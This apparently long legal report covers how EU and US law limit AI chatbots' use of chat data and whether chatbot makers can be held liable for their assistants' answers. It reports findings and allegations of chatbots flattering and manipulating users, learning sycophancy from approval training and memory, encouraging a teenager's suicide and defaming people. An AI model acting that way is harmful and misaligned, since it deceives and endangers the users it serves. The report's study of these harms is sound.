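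### Training models on personal data

The cases did not settle when a company may train a model on personal data. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, is the first Europe-wide guidance on that question. The Irish authority requested it while negotiating with Meta over the company's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts.

According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous. A company that says its model is anonymous must show that the chance of anyone extracting people's data from it, deliberately or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Legitimate interest can justify training, and the EDPB gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of an interest that may qualify. The company must still show that it needs the data and that people's interests don't outweigh its own, which depends partly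 on whether they could reasonably expect this use. If a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase part of the training data or, in serious cases, the model itself.

The EDPB's opinion expressly leaves out several provisions, including those on special categories of data, compatible purposes and data protection by design. These are some of the most important provisions for assistants, because companies train on chats that users wrote to get an answer and that often mention their health. The opinion is also guidance, and companies won't know how strictly authorities apply it until there are decisions.

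In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some of these rules by amending the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposals were still under negotiation in June 2026, according to PPC Land. One amendment would state in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The balancing test would remain, and people would get an unconditional right to object. Another amendment would permit special-category data that remains in a training set despite a company's efforts to keep it out.

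These amendments would make training easier to defend, but they would not have cleared OpenAI on the Garante's findings. The Garante faulted OpenAI for not identifying a legal basis before it started training, and a company would still have to choose one, tell people about it and be able to prove it had done both.

A third proposed amendment, to the definition of personal data, could matter more for manipulation. Information would no longer count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if someone else could. The change might affect training data like Luka's. Luka told the Garante that it improved its model using users' reactions, such as "like" and "love", their satisfaction ratings, and snippets of the surrounding conversations. It said it had removed names and other identifiers and shuffled the snippets, and maintained that the result was no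 longer personal data.

Experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed that models can learn to flatter and manipulate when they are trained on approval. Under a narrower definition of personal data, a company in Luka's position would have a stronger argument that the GDPR doesn't apply to the shuffled snippets, even though they shape how the bot treats everyone. Even under the current definition, a regulator would first have to show that the snippets can identify someone.

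### Fast orders and slow fines

The Garante's most recent case against a chatbot maker ended in July 2026 with a €158,000 fine for Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026), the company broke rules on accountability, information for users, data protection by default, impact assessments and appointing a representative in the EU. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* (2026) adds that the company prepared its impact assessment and appointed its representative late, and that the Garante found problems with its age checks and its safeguards for minors, who were allowed to use the service.

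| Service | First formal step | Fine decided | Time taken | Amount | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Block, February 2, 2023 | April 10, 2025 | 26 months | €5 million | Court challenge, pending in May 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Block, March 30, 2023 | November 2, 2024 | 19 months | €15 million | Annulled on March 18, 2026 |
| Character.AI | Inquiry, November 7, 2024 | July 3, 2026 | 20 months | €158,000 | Company ordered to make corrections |

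The early orders worked much faster. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum essay. The opt-out does the most to limit secondary uses of chats, though it leaves it to users to act. The essay's subtitle, "One Fine, Zero Survivors", is accurate for ChatGPT's launch but omits the Replika fine.

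Regulators have also got results without fines. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its training plans after talks with the Irish authority. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and filters on the model's output. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' public posts, and X agreed within weeks to stop permanently. Italy has kept DeepSeek blocked. Data rules can therefore change what goes into a model, but the Meta and X cases concerned posts on social networks, and neither limited what an assistant may remember about its user.

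Companies seem to comply fastest when they risk losing access to a market or a dataset. Fines are a weaker threat because companies can contest them for years. About €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018 has been annulled or is still being contested, according to an estimate cited by PPC Land. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine for its advertising practices. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules but held that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

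The Rome court noted that an authority outside the lead country can still take provisional measures when people's rights urgently need protection. Under the GDPR, these measures last at most three months and apply only on that authority's own territory. Italy could therefore still block an assistant briefly, but if the company is established in Ireland, the Irish authority would normally have to make any lasting decision.

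The Garante found no infringement for manipulating users in any of the three Italian cases. It examined Replika as it was in early 2023 and ChatGPT during its launch period, before OpenAI had added memory or advertising. Its decisions therefore do not show whether data minimization or purpose limitation can restrain an assistant that draws on months of intimate conversation.

The GDPR's requirement that processing be fair may already support such a case. The EDPB's guidelines on data protection by design list not exploiting people's needs or vulnerabilities as an element of fairness. If a provider used a stored note about the woman's separation to decide when to show her a loan offer, an authority could argue that this was unfair even if she had agreed to personalized ads. The authority would need the company's internal records to prove how the note was used. If the assistant pressured her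 using only what she had typed that evening, the same argument would be harder to make, and the AI Act's ban on certain manipulative practices might fit better.

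## How does American law limit the use of chat data?

Federal privacy laws in the United States protect particular records held by particular organizations, and there is no general federal statute like the GDPR. If the woman in the loan example tells her doctor about her insomnia, the health privacy law HIPAA restricts what the doctor may do with that information. Her bank has similar duties regarding information about her debts. These laws normally don't apply when she tells a general-purpose assistant the same things.

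The limits on chat data come from a children's privacy law, the consumer-protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state privacy acts and wiretap statutes. Together they protect children better than adults, and few of them stop a provider from using an adult's chats to choose ads in its own product.

### Children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires covered services to get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Under the FTC's rules, a service also may not require more data than an activity reasonably needs, or keep the data longer than the purpose for collecting it requires. These two limits are versions of data minimization and a retention limit.

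The FTC tightened the rules in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to meet most of the new requirements. Companies must now have a written retention policy and may not keep children's data indefinitely. They also need separate parental consent to disclose the data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained that disclosing data to train AI is not integral to the service. This restricts third parties from training on children's chats, but a provider does not need the separate consent to train its own model on them.

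COPPA's biggest gap is that it covers only services directed to children and services that actually know a user is under 13. A general assistant may not be covered if a child gives a false age when asked. Parents also can't sue under COPPA, because only the FTC and state governments enforce it. Congress may add to these protections. EPIC reported on August 5, 2026 that the Senate Commerce Committee had advanced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

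### Unfair and deceptive practices

The main federal limit on the use of adults' chat data is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

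Under the deception test, a company's duties depend largely on its own promises. OpenAI promises that advertisers never see conversations, so the FTC could act if OpenAI shared them with advertisers. If OpenAI openly dropped that promise for future chats, the FTC would mostly lose its deception claim over those chats. Old chats have somewhat more protection. The FTC warned in February 2024 that a company may break the law if it quietly rewrites its terms so that it can train AI on data it already holds. This resembles a purpose restriction, except that the company can choose almost any purposes at the start.

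The unfairness test, like the GDPR's fairness requirement, could in principle cover a loan offer timed to exploit the woman's separation. But the FTC would have to prove that the ad caused substantial injury. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how their companion chatbots work and how they use or share personal data from conversations. The FTC did not accuse any of them of a violation in those orders.

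### Orders to destroy a model

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can issue a model deletion order. Such an order requires the company to destroy a model or algorithm that it developed from unlawfully obtained data.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, although the feature was on by default for most of them. Everalbum also used faces from users' photos to develop recognition technology that it sold to businesses, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under its 2021 settlement, the company had to delete those photos, the numerical representations of faces it had made without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

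WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. The US government alleged that the company collected data on children's weight, food and exercise without proper parental consent and kept it indefinitely. Young children could sign up by claiming to be at least 13. Because this was a COPPA case, the government could also seek a fine. In 2022 WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

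A model deletion order removes any manipulative behaviour that the model has learned from users' ratings, which deleting a user's records can't do. But regulators issue these orders because of how a company got the data, not because of what the model does, so an equally manipulative model trained on ratings that users had agreed to share would be safe from such an order.

The remedy is also harder to apply to a large assistant. Everalbum's recognition technology relied heavily on its users' photos, whereas chats make up only part of a large language model's training data. A court might consider it disproportionate to destroy the whole model because some chats were used unlawfully. A regulator could instead order the company to destroy the versions it trained on those chats and return to an earlier one. It would then have to trace any newer models trained on answers from the destroyed versions.

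### Maryland's necessity test and Utah's list

About 20 states have general privacy acts. Most limit a company to data that is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed, so a company can loosen the limit by disclosing more purposes. They also let people opt out of targeted advertising, but they typically define that as advertising based on activity on other companies' websites and apps. Ads that OpenAI selects using someone's ChatGPT history would not meet that definition.

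Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to companies' handling of data since April 2026, sets a stricter test. A company may collect only data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a specific product or service the consumer requested. It may collect, process or share sensitive data, such as health data, only when strictly necessary for that product or service, and may not sell such data at all.

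In Maryland, the consumer's request therefore sets the relevant purpose, not the company's privacy policy. If the woman asked for help with overdue bills, the provider would struggle to show that it strictly needed a health note about her insomnia, or needed to use that note to choose an ad. Its best reply would be that she had requested a personal assistant with memory, for which almost any fact might be useful. The strength of Maryland's rule depends on whether regulators and courts accept that as a "specific" service. The state attorney general enforces the act and, until April 2027, may give a company 60 days to fix a violation.

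Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots prohibits specific uses of chat data rather than requiring that each use be necessary. A supplier may not use what someone types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise, or how the ad appears. The main exception lets a supplier advertise the chatbot itself. The state can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

That law covers only chatbots whose supplier presents them as able to provide therapy or help with a mental-health condition, or that a reasonable person would believe can do so. Utah would bar a therapy app from using the woman's description of her insomnia and separation to select a loan ad, but the law probably wouldn't protect her if she typed the same description into a general assistant.

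### What most chatbot bills require

In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals. Nearly every bill would require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human, and almost every bill that was advancing included a protocol for users in crisis. The Forum describes data provisions as only beginning to appear, though it doesn't count the bills that contain them. Its examples include Maryland's SB 827, which has data minimization or deletion requirements, and Utah's HB 438, which would restrict the use of minors' data for AI training or advertising.

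Five states enacted chatbot laws in 2025: California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah. Only Utah's law restricts advertising based on chats. New York's law defines companion chatbots partly by whether they retain information about a user across sessions, and requires them to make disclosures and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. A company might therefore avoid those duties by removing its chatbot's memory, even if the chatbot still behaved like a close friend.

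### The People-First Chatbot Bill, clause by clause

Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) wrote the *People-First Chatbot Bill* for the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. The model bill proposes data limits and liability rules for all chatbots and all users. Legislators have introduced it in several states, according to EPIC. Section 2 contains the main data rules.

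| Clause of Section 2(1) | What the provider may not do | Effect in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Use personal data from outside the chats to shape answers, unless the user consents and an express request requires it | The assistant can read her inbox only for a task she has asked for |
| (b) | Use chats to select or customize ads | No loan ad based on her question or her earlier chats |
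| (c) | Train on minors' chats, or on adults' chats without opt-in consent | Her chats stay out of training unless she agrees |
| (c) and (d) | Classify someone's personality or behaviour, or use such a classification, beyond what an express request requires | No label such as "impulsive under stress" |
| (e) | Sell chat logs | No sale of her messages to a lender |
| (f) | Keep chat logs for more than 10 years, with legal exceptions | The March chat can stay for a decade |
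| (g) | Penalize users who refuse to allow training | She keeps the same features at the same price |

The advertising clause uses almost the same three-part wording as Utah's law but applies it to every chatbot. It also covers the current conversation, which a ban limited to past chats would miss. But its wording may go too far. A provider may not process chats "to determine whether to display an advertisement". Read literally, this would stop a provider from detecting a conversation about suicide in order to keep ads out of it. An exception for withholding ads would fix the problem.

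Clause (a) treats information a user gives the chatbot, called "input data", differently from other personal data. In June, the assistant could use the woman's March message about her debts without asking her. It is less clear whether it could do the same with an inference that she was about to run out of money. The bill counts inferences as personal data, and she did not provide this one herself, so the provider might need an express request and her consent before using it. A memory system that mixes quotations and inferences in one summary would have to separate them.

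The profiling clauses leave a related gap because they cover only "personality and behavioral characteristics". They would probably cover a note that someone fears failure, but probably not a note that she is behind on three credit cards, which a lender might find more useful. Profiling for user safety is exempt.

The 10-year limit is the weakest of the data rules. It is longer than the fixed storage periods that Google and Anthropic already use, so it would mainly affect chats that a company keeps for as long as the account exists. The limit applies to chat logs, defined as inputs, outputs and records of them. A provider could argue that a memory entry derived from a chat is not such a record and can be kept indefinitely.

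The bill would continue to allow training on adults' chats with their clear, separate consent. Accepting general terms wouldn't count as consent. The bill doesn't restrict what the company trains the model to do, so training could still reward flattery.

Other sections regulate output and design. Section 3 bars chatbots from implying that they provide licensed medical, legal or financial advice, and requires an hourly reminder that the user is talking to a machine. Section 4 requires monthly risk assessments. Section 7 makes a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care, though the person suing would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury. Winters and colleagues don't define "injury", so courts would have to decide whether an unaffordable loan counts as one.

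Suing over data would be much easier. Section 8 treats any breach of the data rules as an injury and lets users claim $5,000 per violation, or their actual damages if those are higher. For breaches of the disclosure rules, the fixed sum is $5,000 in total. If a provider used the chats of one million people to select ads, one violation per person would cost it $5 billion. That would deter misuse even when nobody could show that an ad had changed a purchase.

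Some of those suits would be harder to bring in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a person needs a concrete harm to sue there, even if a legislature has declared the violation an injury. State courts can apply different rules, so plaintiffs would probably prefer to file there.

### Wiretap suits

While legislators debate new rules, plaintiffs' lawyers have been suing under statutes decades older than chatbots. Baker Botts analysed 284 AI-related matters against companies that deploy AI and found that chatbot wiretap claims rose from two in 2021 to 30 in 2025, more than in the previous four years combined. Defendants in 2025 included healthcare companies, insurers, dental practices and universities.

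In a typical claim, a visitor types a question into a chatbot on a company's website, and the text goes to the outside firm that supplies the chatbot. The visitor argues that this firm eavesdropped on her conversation with the company and that the company helped it. Federal wiretap law generally allows interception if one party to the conversation consents, and the company can usually give that consent. California requires consent from every party and allows damages of $5,000 per violation.

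These cases often depend on what the supplier can do with the conversation. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), a federal judge in California held that a software supplier counts as an outsider if it can use the conversations for its own purposes, even if it doesn't. Another judge applied the same test in February 2025 to Google's AI for customer-service calls and let the case continue. Other judges have instead asked whether the supplier actually used the data. Under the capability test, a supplier is safest if it makes itself unable to train on its clients' conversations or otherwise use them for its own purposes. The wiretap statute then works much like a purpose restriction, although it doesn't mention purposes.

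The theory fits ChatGPT less well because someone who writes to ChatGPT is addressing OpenAI itself, so plaintiffs have to identify someone else who received the conversation. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on May 13 against OpenAI alone, accuses the company of disclosing users' confidential information in breach of federal and California wiretap law. The Deep Dive's *Class Action Accuses OpenAI of Routing ChatGPT Queries to Meta and Google* describes the alleged method as tracking technology that sent users' queries to Meta and Google in real time. In September, two other users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy while "strangers" at outside companies read millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

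These suits could make sharing chats with outsiders expensive. They are less likely to affect how a provider uses chats internally, such as to store memories or choose ads. Clear consent also defeats most wiretap claims, so a company might respond by adding another consent checkbox.

### Kentucky against Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its two founders on January 8, 2026. The state called it the first US regulatory suit against a chatbot company (Swift, 2026, *Kentucky suit against Character.AI is first state-level case over chatbots in US*). Much of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns sexual, violent or self-destructive conversations with minors, but all five counts rely at least partly on data.

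Kentucky alleges that manipulation helped Character Technologies obtain children's personal data. According to the state, the company designed chatbots to simulate friendship and empathy, which led children to reveal their feelings and health problems. It then used these disclosures to improve its model and earn subscription revenue. Supporters of data rules usually worry about the reverse, that personal data makes manipulation easier. If Kentucky is right, limiting how a company can use children's disclosures would also reduce its reason to design chatbots that elicit them.

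Kentucky alleges that the company acted deceptively by repurposing existing user data to refine its model without consent. It also alleges that the company unfairly collected children's data and used it commercially. Both claims rest on the state's ordinary consumer-protection act, so a state might be able to pursue something like a purpose restriction without a chatbot law.

A separate count relies on Kentucky's Consumer Data Protection Act, which took effect eight days before the lawsuit, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* notes. The act gives special protection to data from "known" children under 13. Yet Kentucky also alleges that the company doesn't verify ages and suggests that it doesn't know which users are minors. Character Technologies could therefore argue that it had no known children, a weakness COPPA shares. On this count the state asks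 only for a declaration and an injunction, perhaps because the act normally gives companies 30 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue.

Across the whole case, Kentucky seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation, the company's unlawful profits and a ban on further violations. It doesn't specifically ask the court to order the company to destroy the model. Coleman filed an unredacted version of the complaint in October 2026. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes new details from that version, which are about harmful replies rather than the use of data.

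### The class action over children's chats

A parent of two children in Hawaii filed *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* in federal court in California on October 13, 2026. The children are 12 and 16, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026). The parent alleges that ChatGPT draws out information about health and relationships, and that OpenAI builds a profile of each child and trains models on the data.

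The suit relies on California contract law instead of COPPA, which doesn't let families sue and wouldn't protect the 16-year-old. California's Family Code bars minors from making contracts about personal property that isn't in their immediate possession or control. The plaintiffs argue that a child's agreement to let OpenAI use her data is such a contract, so ChatGPT's terms are void for everyone under 18. They make the same argument about the arbitration clause, which could otherwise keep the case out of court. They also argue that the age a child entered doesn't matter and that California law doesn't accept a child's claim that a parent has consented.

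This theory would avoid the problem of proving that OpenAI knew a user's age. But a court would first have to accept that chat data is property under these laws, and that typing messages to a chatbot counts as making a contract about that data. The plaintiffs say they are the first to ask California courts to apply these laws to an AI company.

The families want compensation that includes an equity stake in OpenAI, or its cash value, in proportion to the data each child contributed. They compare OpenAI to a thief who turns stolen grapes into wine and must pay for the wine. The FTC's deletion orders also take away what a company gained from unlawful data, but by destroying the product. Under the families' remedy, the model would survive and the children would receive part of its value. OpenAI could probably comply in future by getting valid parental consent, without changing what data it retains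 or how it trains its models.

Eight states sued OpenAI the next day, mainly over ChatGPT's safety. Their secondary claim is that the company used children's data without proper consent, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Montana's suit includes a claim under the state's privacy law.

### Could the federal government override state rules?

Most of these limits for adults come from state law, so their force depends partly on whether the federal government can override (preempt) them. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI laws in general. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Baker Botts.

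In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funds. An executive order can't itself cancel a state law. Baker Botts expects the order's exception for child safety to protect the core of most chatbot bills. But that exception appears in the section on legislation the White House should propose to Congress and doesn't expressly limit the task force.

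The order also called on the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful output. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a draft. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that under the draft, a law such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act would be preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right, its theory would threaten output rules more than data rules, because a state that bans the sale of chats or their use in advertising doesn't require an assistant to change a truthful answer.

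Colorado replaced its act in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. State law can thus change during a period of federal pressure even when nobody has established that the federal government can force the change.

Congress is considering a narrower proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, the July bill would preserve generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules for companies that deploy AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft, circulated in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have preempted state laws for three years.

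Maryland's privacy act should be safe under that wording, because it applies to companies in general. The People-First bill's limits on advertising and memory also fall outside the three areas, but its monthly risk reports might not, because companies such as OpenAI both develop and deploy their models. In November Trahan called for a version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which should strengthen her position.

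## Can a company be held liable for what its assistant says?

American judges have allowed injury suits against chatbot makers to go ahead, but the best-known one settled before trial and the largest group is still at an early stage. To win such a case, a plaintiff may have to overcome Section 230, fit the claim into an older area of law such as product liability or defamation, and connect the assistant's words to an injury. EU law has no equivalent to Section 230 for an assistant's own answers, but it limits which injuries count.

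### Who provides the information?

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, largely to protect websites from lawsuits over their users' posts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set out a three-part test in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). A company has a defence if it provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and someone else provided that information.

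An assistant's maker can probably show that it provides an interactive computer service, since the statute defines the term broadly. Plaintiffs often try to avoid the "publisher or speaker" part by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling, because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product did not depend on what anyone posted.

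The hardest thing for AI companies to show is that someone else provided the information. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. When a model composes a sentence that no user or website has written, the company will find it hard to name another author. For example, ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his sons, a claim nobody else had written.

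A company could reply that its model learned from other people's text and answers at the user's request, so it only rearranges what others provide. Courts have protected search engines that do something similar. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), another federal appeals court applied Section 230 to Google after a search excerpt ran two court cases together and seemed to link a man to a child sex offence. Without such protection, companies could be sued over any error their assistants repeated from a website.

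This argument is stronger for quotations than for advice. If an assistant repeats the interest rate on a lender's website, the lender provided that figure. If the assistant adds that the woman in the loan example can comfortably afford the repayments, the model produced that judgment. When an assistant flatters a user by endorsing their belief, the company could say that the belief came from the user, but the assistant supplied the endorsement.

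### *Bouck v. Meta*

In *Bouck v. Meta*, a federal judge in California considered who provides AI-written text. Scammers had used ads on Facebook and Instagram to promote a Chinese penny stock. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated some of the ads' text and images. If an advertiser asked for an ad promising astronomical weekly returns, the tool would produce many versions with new wording and pictures.

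On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defence at that stage of the case. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' input, but held that it "is still the creation of Meta". The same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he dismissed a similar suit in which the plaintiffs argued only that Meta's algorithms spread the scammers' ads. Section 230 protected Meta in that case because the scammers alone had written the fraudulent content.

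A post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that *Bouck* could apply to generative AI in general. On that reading, Section 230 would cover an assistant that reproduces existing text word for word, but not one that writes something new. Under the two rulings, the assistant's provider in the loan example could probably rely on Section 230 if a lender wrote the ad beneath the woman's answer, but probably not if the provider's own model rewrote the ad to mention sleepless nights.

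Meta lost on Section 230 but still won the case. On June 11, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* because a federal securities statute bars suits of this kind under state law. If Meta had helped to write false statements that led people to buy shares, the case was about securities fraud. The plaintiffs' argument for getting past Section 230 had therefore defeated their other claims. In July, another judge in the same district used this reasoning to dismiss two similar suits, according to Eric Goldman's blog. A suit over a consumer loan would not normally meet this obstacle.

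*Bouck* is also only a trial-court ruling, and Seeborg had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers.

The Ninth Circuit weakened Section 230's practical value to companies on August 10, 2026, when it held that the statute is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit. A company that loses an argument about immunity from suit can usually appeal at once, because such immunity is meant to spare it the litigation. With a defence to liability, it normally has to wait for a final judgment. A chatbot maker in California may now have to hand over internal documents and go through a trial before an appeals court considers its Section 230 argument. That gives the company a stronger reason to settle, which would leave the legal question undecided.

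### Defects, warnings and causes

Most injury suits against chatbot makers claim both strict product liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a maker has to pay when a defect in its product injures someone, even if it took reasonable care. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that the company did not take reasonable care.

Strict liability traditionally covers products but not services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its court filings, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In social media cases, one California judge treated Facebook as a service, while a federal judge considered each disputed feature separately. The federal judge's approach would let a court treat an assistant's memory as a product without deciding whether the whole assistant is one.

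To prove a design defect in California, a plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than ordinary users would expect, or that the design's risks outweighed its benefits. Under the second test, courts consider whether a safer design was feasible. The National Law Review article suggests that language models may not fit this analysis, because no programmer wrote the harmful sentence. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses certain words.

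That makes it difficult to trace a harmful answer to something inside the model, but a plaintiff may not need to. She could compare the assistant with an earlier version, or with the same version with one feature turned off. Jain and colleagues tested models' sycophancy this second way, with and without a memory profile. ChatGPT users can already turn memory off, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that an assistant without memory is not feasible, although it could argue that it is less useful.

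To win a failure-to-warn claim, a plaintiff must show that the company knew or should have known of a risk that users would not recognize, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. In the small heart-rate experiment by Wei and colleagues, telling participants about the sensing did little to reduce the chatbot's influence on their opinions. This gives some reason to doubt that warnings help users much, so a warning might protect the company in court more than it protects them.

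Causation is usually the hardest part to prove. The plaintiff has to show that the defect contributed to the injury and that the injury was foreseeable. People who are harmed after long conversations with an assistant often have other troubles, such as an illness or a family conflict, so jurors have to judge how much the assistant contributed to the harm.

In some cases about toxic substances, American courts look for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk. If a risk doubles, half of the cases among exposed people would not have occurred otherwise, so for any one person the exposure is as likely as not to be the cause. The figures from Jain and colleagues allow a similar comparison for memory and sycophantic answers:

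- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 75% ÷ 30% = 2.5 times the rate without memory
- Claude Sonnet 4: 69% ÷ 36% = 1.9 times
- GPT 4.1 Mini: 89% ÷ 73% = 1.2 times

Only Gemini's rate of flattering answers more than doubled with memory. A flattering answer from either of the other two would more likely than not have been flattering without it. A plaintiff would also have to connect the answer to an injury, and this experiment did not measure injuries. But she might not need to show a doubled risk, because California's "substantial factor" test can cover a cause that worked together with others.

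Foreseeability is especially difficult when someone other than the user is hurt. A woman suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to give anyone a warning that might have prevented it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

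### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Seltzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in 2023 and became attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from other activities and talked to the chatbot about suicide. In February 2024 he told it he could come home to it right away. The chatbot urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

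That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. Garcia argued that Character Technologies had deliberately designed its chatbots to seem human, released them without adequate protection for children, and failed to warn parents. Her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful-death suit of its kind against an AI company.

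In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue, including claims against Google. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because a human-like manner is a design choice that users experience only through what the chatbot says.

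Character Technologies also argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's speech. Conway held that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. In her view, the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She left open whether chatbot output has constitutional protection, and the company could have raised the issue again with more evidence. In July 2025 she refused to let it appeal the question before trial.

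The company did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, so Conway did not rule on it. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the design was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Other plaintiffs can cite Conway's reasoning, but it does not bind other judges.

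### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Unlike design claims, which concern what an assistant does to its user, defamation law protects the people the assistant talks about. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit about gun rights. ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Riehl soon established that this was untrue and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

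A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on several grounds, each enough to defeat the claim. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and the signs that it could not read the document he had linked to. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, and as a public figure he had to prove more than negligence. He also could not recover damages, because the false statement had not harmed him.

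The ruling leaves chatbot companies open to defamation claims. A private person would have a much stronger case if her employer believed a similar story and fired her. But general warnings helped OpenAI even though ChatGPT had stated the falsehood confidently. A complaint under the GDPR's accuracy principle, by contrast, would not require proof of damage.

### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The largest group of chatbot injury cases is a set of suits against OpenAI in California's state courts. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve of them and recommended San Francisco as the location (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and the shared legal questions, though the cases may still have separate trials. OpenAI supported the petition, while the parents of Adam Raine, whose lawyers had filed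 the earliest suit, opposed it.

Eight of the twelve cases were part of the original petition. Five concern people who died, including 16-year-old Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. The other three concern adults who say ChatGPT caused their delusions and, in two cases, suicidal thoughts. In all eight cases, the plaintiffs claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. In four, they also rely on the California law against helping or encouraging suicide.

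These plaintiffs allege that OpenAI fostered dependency through "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details", along with human-like mannerisms, flattery, pressure to keep chatting and constant availability. The petition describes these allegations as common to the eight cases and does not discuss the four that joined later.

If a jury found that memory was a design defect, product liability would start to work like a data rule. OpenAI could reduce its risk by storing fewer intimate details or keeping them out of emotional conversations. But jurors may never decide on memory separately, because they could find the overall design defective without saying which feature caused the injury.

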